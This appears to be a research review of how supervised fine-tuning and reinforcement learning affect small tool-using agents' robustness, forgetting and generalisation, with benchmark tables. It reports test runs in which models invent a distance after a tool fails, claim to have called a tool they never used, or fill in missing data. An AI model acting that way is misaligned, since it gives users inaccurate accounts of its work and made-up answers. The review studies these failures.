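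The distance tool requires a code called "mode", which was 2 in the training data. In a related test, the tool returned a message that it now required mode 3. The reinforcement-learning model repeated the call with mode 3. In its example run, the supervised model correctly noted the change but invented a meaning for it: the second place was now the main point and the first a sub-point. Instead of correcting the call, it looked up a phone number to find the name of the "sub-point". Across the test set, the supervised model scored zero for adapting to this message.

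Trying something else is not always enough. The reinforcement-learning model scored 1.00 for its reaction to the new mode, yet its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.5%. It had reached 78.5% on the same test after only 160 training steps.

The reinforcement-learning model's advantage also shrank when the reply gave less help. When the reply was a plain error message about the price tool, the model scored 0.15 for trying another route, below the untuned model's 0.58. When tools returned nothing, it kept between 55% and 76% of its ordinary score, depending on the tool, and the supervised model kept almost the same range. The reinforcement-learning model had learned to follow instructions in a reply, but not to detect a missing answer.

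Zhou and colleagues provide an independent comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. They made the first tool call fail every time, with errors such as a timeout or a malformed reply, and checked whether the next call was correct. These are the scores in per cent, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No error | Fall after an error | Score after an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
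| Untuned | 60.8 | 23.7 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.7 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 31.5 | 32.3 |

The supervised model almost never recovered when something went wrong. An ordinary test would have missed this damage, because the model did about as well as the untuned one when nothing went wrong. The difference between the untuned and reinforcement-learning models is small enough to be chance, since each drop in performance has a margin of error of about 7 points.

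### How one bad step spoils a run

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 95% per step, an agent finishes 90% of two-step tasks and 74% of six-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

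H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a task success rate of 50%, H is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 steps at 99%. A small loss of accuracy per step can therefore rule out long tasks.

Real runs can be worse than this because the steps are not independent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake stays in an agent's working material, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The result can be wrong even when it is consistent with everything in the history.

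In one example from the Beijing environment, Lv and colleagues had slightly changed the name of the coordinates tool. The supervised model used the old name and got an error, so it had coordinates for only one of the two places it needed to calculate the distance between. It wrote that it would use "the known parameters" and called the distance tool with a latitude and longitude for the second place that appear nowhere in the task. A distance calculated from these would look normal in the history, with no sign at later steps that half of the input was made up.

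Mistakes in the history can also make new ones more likely, even when the later step doesn't need the earlier result. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did, and the decline was larger than the length of the history could explain.

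Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result and not just a likely continuation, or that the models benefit from no longer having their earlier reasoning in the history. The experiment planted errors in the model's own answers, so it did not test errors that come from outside, such as misleading tool replies.

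Observations of real agents fit this account but can't prove it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks produce more failed edits, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

The same paper models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a contaminated run either recovers with probability r, because the model notices and repairs the error, or fails for good with probability b. The chance that it recovers before it fails is r / (r + b). If b is 10%, a model with an r of 30% recovers three quarters of its contaminated runs, and one with an r of 2% recovers a sixth. A model that has stopped reacting to tool replies has a low r, which an ordinary test on clean tools barely measures.

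### Repeating the order of the calls

The model also learns the order of tool calls from the worked solutions. In the Beijing training data, finding a place from its phone number always takes two calls, one to get the name and one to get the coordinates. Lv and colleagues added a tool that does it in one. The new tool accounted for 11.7% of the untuned model's calls, 14.5% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after supervised tuning. The supervised model's accuracy hardly changed because the two-call method still worked, so the habit only added an unnecessary step.

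In a harder test, Lv and colleagues reversed the circle of tools, so that a name, for example, led to a phone number instead of coordinates. Both tuned models' scores fell by more than half from their ordinary level. Although the tool descriptions stated the new inputs and outputs, the models often acted as if the training order still applied.

Part of this fall may come from the task itself, because the untuned model also lost 31% of its score. But tuning also lowered the absolute score for much of the supervised run, to 16.9% after 200 steps, 13.4% after 400 and 15.1% after 600, compared with 20.2% for the untuned model. The score then jumped to 39.7% at 800 steps, while ordinary accuracy changed little, so it is risky to draw conclusions from any single checkpoint.

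A tuned model can memorise values as well as sequences. The price tool returns a discounted price, and in training adult tickets cost half the original price and child tickets a fifth. A test changed the adult figure to a tenth. In one run, the supervised model wrote that the discount factor was now 0.1 and that 18.8 divided by 0.1 was 94. The right answer is 188, and dividing by the old child rate of 0.2 gives 94. The supervised model's accuracy across the test set fell to 68.9%, while the reinforcement-learning model's stayed at 92.3%.

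### What reinforcement learning does and doesn't fix

Lv and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods by their training signals. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the recorded action, which it can do in clean recordings without using the tools' replies. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in the live environment and loses reward if it ignores an error and gives a wrong answer. This explanation fits the results for redirected tools well, but it remains a hypothesis because the two training runs also differed in learning rate, number of steps and the ordinary accuracy they reached.

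The reinforcement-learning model loses its advantage when the request is buried in a long, chatty message, scoring 61.0% to the supervised model's 75.2%. A developer whose tools are stable but whose users ramble might reasonably choose the supervised model.

Neither method taught the model when to give up. In one test, a necessary tool failed permanently, with no alternative, so the right response was to say that the task could not be done. The untuned model did so in 12.2% of cases and the supervised model in 0.2%. In one run, the supervised model received a message that the distance tool was unavailable, but replied that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement-learning model acknowledged the same error, then proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and gave that as its answer. In another run, it correctly said that the task could not be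 done.

The models made similar inventions when questions lacked information. When asked for the district of an unnamed place, the supervised model made no tool call, wrote that it had used the tool, and answered with "adname", the database's label for a district. The reinforcement-learning model received coordinates for two places with one latitude missing, copied the latitude from the other place, and reported a distance of 8,312.0 metres.

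Both failures are unsurprising given the training data. Every task had an answer, so supervised training contained no refusals to imitate, and a refusal could never earn the reward for a correct answer. Lin and colleagues had seen a related problem when fine-tuning small function-calling models. As the models got better at choosing a function from a list, they got worse at recognising when none fitted. The team added 7,500 examples of this situation to the training data.

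### Does robustness decline as training continues?

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training steps increase, but their summary table does not show this for the supervised model. The first three rows give the change from the model's score on ordinary tasks, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks that it correctly refused, all in per cent. The two columns on the right give results for their remedy, which adds disturbed traces to the training data.

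| Test, as labelled | Untuned | 200 steps | 800 steps | 200 steps, disturbed traces added | 800 steps, disturbed traces added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tool forbidden | −29.8 | −67.7 | −50.4 | +28.6 | −4.1 |
| Failed tool names its replacement | −8.5 | −48.2 | −45.3 | +26.5 | −5.3 |
| Dependencies reversed | −8.5 | −39.9 | −28.0 | +22.7 | −9.8 |
| Correct refusals | 12.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

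The largest falls come at 200 steps, and the model then recovers somewhat. On the forbidden-tool test, its accuracy rose at each later checkpoint, from 21.1% at 200 steps to 37.3%, 39.8% and 40.8%.

Other results in the appendix support the claim better. When the forbidden tool was the distance tool, the supervised model kept 78% of its ordinary score at 200 steps and 63% at 800. The reinforcement-learning model kept between 82% and 93% on the three versions of this test after 40 steps, but between 70% and 80% after 280. Its accuracy on these tests was still rising, but more slowly than its accuracy on ordinary tasks. The supervised model had learned its bad habits by step 200, and the evidence that more training made them worse is mixed.

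The summary table gives changes as proportions of the ordinary score, not as percentage points. The 50.4% fall on the forbidden-tool test is a fall from 82.3% to 40.8%, or 41.5 points. That result is for the price tool, the worst of the three tools tested.

The ordinary score at 200 steps was only 65.6%. At that stage the model made fewer calls per task than it did later. It scored higher when the question was vaguer (79.0%) or padded with irrelevant text (84.7%), so the ordinary wording seems to have led it to stop too early. Any change measured against such a low score looks better than it should, which helps explain how a model can appear to improve by 28.6% when a tool is forbidden.

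The third is more serious. The summary table's row for reversed dependencies appears to contain results from the wrong test. Its figures for the untuned model and all four supervised checkpoints match the appendix results for the medical setting to the decimal. In the appendix, reversing the dependencies lowered the supervised model's score by 74% at 200 steps and 52% at 800, far more than the summary table shows. The row for redirected tools doesn't match its appendix results either, where the score fell by between 21% and 41% at 800 steps, depending on the tool.

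### Training on traces where something goes wrong

The remedy, which Lv and colleagues call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, keeps supervised learning and changes the data. They replace 30% of the clean traces with altered copies:

D = (1 − α) · D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean), with α = 0.3

D_clean is the original set of traces, and G is a procedure that alters them in one of three ways. It can insert an unexpected reply, such as a message that a tool has moved, followed by a corrective action for the model to imitate. It can insert a fatal error followed by a refusal. Or it can reword the tools' names and documentation so that the names no longer predict which tool is right.

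At 800 steps, the fall on the forbidden-tool test shrank from 50.4% to 4.1%, and correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Lv and colleagues also tried other proportions and each kind of disturbance alone. These are the results at 800 steps, with the third column under its published label:

| Training data | Familiar tool forbidden | Failed tool names its replacement | Dependencies reversed | Correct refusals |
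| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean traces only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three kinds, 20% | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4 |
| All three kinds, 30% | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| All three kinds, 40% | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4 |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

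Between 20% and 40%, the kind of disturbance matters much more than the exact proportion. Training on unexpected replies nearly removed the problem with redirected tools but did nothing for refusals, while training on fatal errors did the reverse. Recovering from an error and recognising a hopeless one seem to be separate skills, so a developer who wants both has to include both kinds of disturbance in the training data.

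Rewording the tools accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the column for reversed dependencies. Since new names don't indicate the order of calls, this result makes more sense if the column actually shows the medical setting, where every tool has a new name. The published figures therefore don't establish that the remedy helps with reversed dependencies, the change that most harmed both kinds of tuned model.

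The near-perfect refusal score should also be interpreted narrowly. The training data contained examples of refusing after fatal errors, and the test measured the same behaviour. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without reference to the specific variations in the test, but the broad categories are the same. The result shows that a small model readily learns to refuse after such errors once it has examples, but not that it would recognise other kinds of impossible task, such as a question with missing information. The appendix gives no absolute scores for the models trained this way, so it is also unclear whether the added traces reduced their accuracy on ordinary tasks.

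Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving one whole category of disturbance, runtime errors, out of training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on tasks with altered questions, tool lists and tool descriptions. Its performance fell by 23.1 points after a runtime error, compared with 31.5 for a model trained the same way on clean tasks. Among the remaining failures, the model less often gave up without calling a tool and more often made a wrong call, so it seems to have learned to keep trying more than to work out what went wrong. The untuned model's performance fell by about as much, so on this measure the disturbed training data mainly prevented damage that clean training would have done.

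### How far the Beijing results carry

Synthetic tools might fail in unrealistically tidy ways. As one check for this, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, that returns real driving distances. They then collected new training and test data and retrained both models. The curves had the same shape as before. The reinforcement-learning model kept more of its accuracy when tool names changed, and it adapted to redirection, while the supervised model did not. Both models rarely refused impossible tasks.

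This shows that the results don't depend on made-up distances. The rest of the environment is unchanged, with one real tool among twelve, the same kinds of task, and failures that the researchers chose. Real services fail in messier ways, and the size of each effect could be quite different in another system.

The experiment also used a single 7-billion-parameter model. It shows that a small model can acquire these habits, but it can't show that small size causes them, because no larger model was trained on the same traces.

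## The effect of model size and length of training

The bad habits that Lv and colleagues found in their 7B model could have come from its size, its data or the way they trained it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data and schedule, then compare each with its untuned version. Large size alone doesn't guarantee success, since the 70B model tuned on Agent-FLAN data also did badly in unfamiliar environments.

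The most thorough comparison of this kind used models trained on mathematics rather than tool use, but it is still the best place to start because it varied model size, training length and data type separately.

### Four sizes, one set of solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained four base models from the Qwen3 family on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. A 32B model from the same family wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Each solution has a long passage of reasoning, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy summary. Every model went through the data eight times with the same settings. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training:

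| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME24) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
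| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The 14B model improved on every test, although it was trained only on mathematics. The 1.7B model got worse on five of the six, including both mathematics tests. Ren and colleagues describe the smaller model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. This is a little too harsh, because its score for broad knowledge rose by almost 12 points and its score for spotting invented information rose from 41.8% to 59.4%.

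The 4B and 8B models are also small by the usual definition, but they improved almost everywhere. In this experiment, the important difference was between 1.7B and 4B, not between small and large models.

Some of these scores depend more on whether the model finishes its answer than on its knowledge. The science questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%, yet the untuned 1.7B and 4B models scored below 15%. They must often have failed to give a usable answer. Part of the 4B model's 23-point gain probably comes from learning to give one.

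### Copying the length of the reasoning

Ren and colleagues think that weak models copy the length of the reasoning but not its method. After training, the 1.7B model's answers to the science questions averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, while the 14B model's averaged 9,000. In one number theory problem, the 1.7B model found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit. The 14B model checked each candidate once, confirmed the result by another method and answered.

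The researchers also measured how well the two trained models predicted 11 of the longest training solutions. The 14B model gave 89% of the tokens a higher probability than the smaller model did. Its advantage was largest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Eleven solutions is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that the small model had learned the local calculations better than the decisions about when to check, switch or stop.

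The 1.7B model predicted the training solutions less well than the 14B model did and got no better at mathematics. It had failed to learn what the solutions were meant to teach, which is different from overfitting in the usual sense.

A second experiment shows that this depended heavily on the form of the solutions. Ren and colleagues trained the models on the summaries alone, without the long reasoning, and none of the 1.7B model's six scores fell by more than half a point. Its score for following instructions rose from 35.0% to 40.6%, and its science score rose to 27.1%, which is about what guessing would earn. The 14B model, in contrast, needed the long reasoning to do well in contest mathematics, scoring 66.0% with it and 17.0% without it. A developer with a very small model may therefore get better results from shorter examples, even when longer ones contain more information.

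The size at which long reasoning starts to help also differs between model families. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model's science score fell from 21.0% to 10.4%, while the 7B model improved in science, programming and mathematics.

The same training schedule may not suit every model size. The 1.7B model's answers were still far too long at the end of training, so perhaps it needed more time or a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. But its mathematics score barely changed between four passes through the data (56.5%) and eight (56.2%).

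### A narrow game with broad benefits

Narrow training data does not always produce narrow skills. Ren and colleagues trained the same models on 20,000 rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The solutions contain a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. They also trained InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model from another developer:

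| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 57.1 | 9.1 → 6.3 | 14.3 → 18.7 | 35.0 → 29.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 → 83.8 | 20.6 → 25.0 | 14.6 → 38.6 | 49.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 87.6 | 29.1 → 32.8 | 37.5 → 41.6 | 54.8 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 91.5 | 37.5 → 43.8 | 41.8 → 53.0 | 64.2 → 61.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 54.5 | 17.6 → 22.1 | 20.9 → 25.3 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

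Training on the game raised the 14B model's mathematics score to 91.5%, compared with 82.4% after training on short solutions to real mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned a procedure from the game: break the problem up, try an approach, go back if it fails and check the result.

InternLM2.5-20B was the largest of the five models but gained less than one point in mathematics. It started out much weaker than Qwen3-14B, and the researchers suggest that a model needs enough prior knowledge to apply the procedure to other subjects. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will learn from its training data.

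All five models got worse at following instructions, which matters for agents because they work under written rules. Countdown also differs from many collections of agent traces in that its solutions, though narrow in subject, involve a lot of searching and correcting. Clean traces from a booking system, for example, may show the same successful sequence of calls thousands of times, with nothing to correct.

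### Early checkpoints that look overfitted

How long training lasts can change the conclusion completely. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model three times with different random seeds and tested it along the way. One pass through the data takes 80 steps. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Test | Untuned | 20 steps | 80 steps | 320 steps | 640 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
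| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Programming | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

After one pass through the training data, mathematics scores had risen by 13 points and instruction-following scores had fallen by 6. Further training on the same data reversed the drop, although a developer who stopped after one pass would reasonably suspect overfitting. Training on programming solutions produced a similar fall and recovery.

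The length of the answers suggests why. On science questions, it rose from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 steps, then fell to 9,000 by the end. The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to make progress in them. Answer length is easy to record, so it could serve as a warning that a checkpoint is still in this early stage.

Training at a lower learning rate made the problem look worse. In a separate single-pass experiment, the instruction-following score was 54.3% at the usual learning rate and 40.5% at one fifth of it, probably because training at the lower rate had not progressed far enough for the score to recover.

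With training held at 640 steps, eight passes through about 2,500 solutions produced better results than one pass through all 20,480. The science scores were 59.9% and 46.8%, respectively, and the instruction-following scores were 63.4% and 59.8%. More variety still helped when the number of passes was the same, since eight passes through the full set did better than both.

### Schedules that did cause overfitting

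To find out when training becomes excessive, Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes to 16 and tried three schedules on the 14B model. In the mildest, the learning rate fell gradually towards zero, as in the main experiment. In the others it stayed constant after a short warm-up, at either the usual value or twice that value. The final scores in per cent were:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
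| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 8 passes, falling rate | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 passes, falling rate | 95.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 passes, constant rate | 94.9 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 passes, constant rate, doubled | 90.7 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of training passes did little harm as long as the learning rate decreased during training. When the rate stayed constant at its usual value, the drop in performance was modest and mostly limited to following instructions. Keeping the rate constant at twice that value caused clear overfitting. The programming score peaked at 51.3% after four passes and ended at 30.9%, below the untuned model's score, and the answers grew longer again.

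MATH500 alone would hardly have revealed this, because its score fell only 3 points from its peak, while the programming score fell 20. Scores also fluctuated late in training. Science was at 42.3% after 12 passes and 57.2% after 14, so a developer who tests only one late checkpoint could get an unusually high or low score.

The researchers ran this test only on the 14B model, so we can't infer from it how much training a 2B or 4B model can take. Longer training on worked reasoning also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

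### Small models that learned from agent traces

In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to that of a small agent. They recorded a 32B model answering questions by searching Wikipedia and running Python code, and kept about 2,000 successful traces. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from 0.5B to 7B, on those traces.

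Two of the eight test sets came from the same collections as the training questions. The other six were unfamiliar and included questions that require combining three facts instead of two, arithmetic with large numbers, and olympiad mathematics. The table shows average scores in per cent, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the untuned models' scores when they reasoned step by step without tools.

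| Size | Familiar sets, as agent | Unfamiliar sets, as agent | Unfamiliar sets, untuned, no tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 2.7 → 32.5 | 1.5 → 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 1.5B | 15.4 → 44.9 | 5.5 → 22.5 | 16.2 |
| 3B | 34.6 → 51.2 | 16.7 → 27.7 | 22.1 |
| 7B | 51.4 → 56.7 | 31.6 → 34.2 | 27.4 |

Models of every size improved on the unfamiliar questions, and the smaller ones gained the most, almost the reverse of the mathematics experiment. But much of the gain came from a very low starting point, because the smallest untuned models often wrote code that could not run. The three smallest tuned agents, which are far smaller than the models most developers would use, made a smaller but still real gain of about 6 points each over the untuned models working without tools.

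The tuned agents also had weaknesses that depended on size:

- The smallest models wrote the most invalid code. Kang and colleagues reduced this by having the agent generate eight candidate actions at each step, discarding those that failed to run and choosing the one with the most common result. That costs extra computation at every step.
- Smaller models searched less. They often relied on the first document they found, even when it did not contain the answer.
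- The 3B and 7B models did worse on MATH500 as tuned agents than they had done untuned and without tools. The 7B model scored 62.2% as an agent, compared with 71.8% before.
- The 7B model's score on one set of olympiad problems fell from 10.0% to 5.5%, or from 20 problems to 11.

The MATH500 result may have a cause other than overfitting. The 32B teacher also scored lower as an agent (69.2%) than without tools (79.2%), so its students may have inherited a method that does not suit these questions. Kang and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a lot of college-level mathematics in the step-by-step form.

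In this experiment, only the questions were unfamiliar. The tools stayed the same and each run had at most five steps, so the results can't show whether the models had memorised tool names or would cope with a changed search tool.

In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations, in which an agent helps customers with orders, flights or telephone service. They tuned five Qwen3 models and compared each with its untuned version. The average score on two customer-service benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 36.0% at 1.7B, from 21.7% to 56.7% at 4B and from 28.5% to 69.4% at 14B. A 30B model gained about as much as the 14B one.

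So the 1.7B model improved, but less than the larger models. This comparison is less controlled than Ren and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues gave the larger models more varied examples of each kind of task. The models had also been trained on the tasks in one of the five test domains, so the averages partly reflect familiarity with those tasks. The 1.7B model did not improve at all in another domain, airline service on the newer benchmark.

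Extra parameters do not guarantee better imitation. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained agents with 5, 10 and 50 million parameters from scratch on the same demonstrations. In a household task where the agent has to ask about unclear instructions, their success rates were 51.5%, 67.2% and 41.0%, respectively. In Crafter, a survival game, all three sizes did equally well. These results can't be used to study forgetting, because the models had no earlier training to lose, but they are a reason not to assume a smooth trend with size.

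### Whether forgetting grows with size

Recent experiments on forgetting disagree about the direction of the effect. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that larger models forgot more. They tuned four Qwen2.5-Instruct models on small text tasks, such as simplifying a passage or writing a headline, with 1,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, less than 0.5% of the model's size. The forgetting scores below are averages over six tests of general ability:

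| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score before tuning | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Points lost after ordinary tuning | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Points lost with a penalty for drifting | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The share of the original score that was lost also grew with model size, from 19% to 31%, so the larger models' higher starting scores don't explain the trend. The learning rate is a likelier explanation. Riemer and colleagues chose it in trial runs with the 3B model and used it for every size, and it may have been too high for the larger ones.

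The last row comes from training with a penalty that grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of the untuned model. The penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size, and forgetting no longer increased steadily with size, but the models learned slightly less of the new tasks.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained models of different sizes on English text until all had the same loss, then tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed target. The larger models forgot less English.

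Their explanation is limited storage. A language model can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a small model trained on a vast amount of text may be nearly full, and anything new then has to overwrite something old. The concern is realistic because developers often train small models on far more text per parameter than large ones, to get the best quality from a model that is cheap to run. But most of the models in these experiments were tiny, many with only 6 million parameters, and it is unclear how close a typical 4B or 8B model is to its limit. When Marek and colleagues taught a 1B Llama model a hardware design language, a similar penalty removed almost all forgetting, so that model at least had spare capacity.

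In two other studies, larger models also forgot less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7B Qwen2.5 model kept its ability in other languages much better than a 0.5B one, and forgetting worsened as the amount of tuning data grew. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models could lose up to 80% of their progress from pretraining, while larger ones kept more. Mixing in 1% pretraining data reduced the loss.

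Past studies disagree about how model size affects forgetting. According to Riemer and colleagues, a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that found more.

The results may be compatible, because the experiments hold different things constant. Marek and colleagues matched the models by starting loss and by how much they learned, which isolates the effect of storage space. Riemer and colleagues gave every model the same examples and learning rate, which is closer to what a developer does when swapping models in an existing recipe. Both found that the training method matters more than size. In Riemer's experiment, using a 1.5B model instead of a 14B model roughly halved the forgetting, while adding the penalty to the 14B model cut it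 by nine tenths.

The length of training affects how completely a model loses an ability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then tuned them on sequences that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing patterns but could still interpret them in context, and their ability to interpret them faded only after much longer tuning. If models in practical use behave the same way, an ability that vanishes early in tuning may be easy to restore. This would fit Goedel-Prover-V2, which regained much of its tool-calling ability after training on 100 traces.

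### From mathematics to tool use

The mathematics results apply only partly to agents. Ren and colleagues' models wrote one long answer to each problem, without tools, so they never had to handle an unexpected reply. An early mistake could affect their later input only through the text they had written themselves.

A similar fall and recovery occurred in tool use. In the Beijing environment, the supervised model's accuracy when it was forbidden to use the familiar price tool nearly doubled between 200 and 800 training steps, so an early test would have been too pessimistic there too. But its refusals of impossible tasks did not recover, since more passes through traces without refusals cannot teach a model when to refuse. Longer training seems most likely to restore an ability when the training data gives the model practice in using it.

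The finding about repetition also may not hold for narrow agent traces. Training on the same worked mathematics problems eight times gives a model more practice at reasoning, and the numbers and methods vary from problem to problem. Repeating traces from one booking system as often gives it practice too, but also more chances to memorise the tool names and the order of calls.

Ren and colleagues also started from base models, partly to study new abilities separately from the loss of old ones. Developers often start from an Instruct model, which has more skills to lose. A 4B Instruct model could forget useful skills under a training schedule that improved a 4B base model.

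No experiment has yet trained several sizes of model on the same agent traces and then changed the tools. The Beijing environment would suit this well because it already includes altered tools. Such a test could show whether a 30B model also keeps calling a tool whose description forbids its use, or whether only small models do this.

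## Training data and methods that change the outcome

Running costs often determine the size of a small agent's model before training starts, but the developer can still choose the training examples and method. Whether those choices can prevent overfitting depends partly on whether supervised fine-tuning inherently makes models memorise, or does so only when the training data make memorising easy. Researchers still disagree about this.

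### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a visual navigation task and an arithmetic card game. In the card game, General Points, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule.

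When the rules changed after training, models trained by supervised fine-tuning kept applying the old ones, while those trained by reinforcement learning adapted. The result was similar when the images changed instead.

However, Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They found this first stage necessary because it stabilised the format of the answers. They therefore compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

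Small agents may need the first stage, tuning on traces, even more, because reinforcement learning can teach a model little if it almost never succeeds. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a project on training data for coding and terminal agents, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, and its score on a set of software repair tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. When they tuned the model on traces first, reinforcement learning raised its score from 23.7% to 35.7%.

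Most replies to the claim concern the training data. For example, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and proposes closing the gap with RL by filtering the supervised examples. Other researchers changed the prompts, or the source or number of examples.

### Prompts that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 solved card hands and on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with a good next move found by a search program. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the tests, the prompt gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

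The tuned Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" environment in which the prompt specified the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of those puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Early in training, both models had mostly used the new names when told to, so they lost this ability with further tuning.

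The remedy was to vary that part of the prompt. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words to stand for the moves and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the examples. The table gives Qwen's success rates in per cent, with the three sets of new move names averaged:

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, new move names | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar | Cards, face cards count 5 | Cards, face cards count 11 to 13 |
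| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
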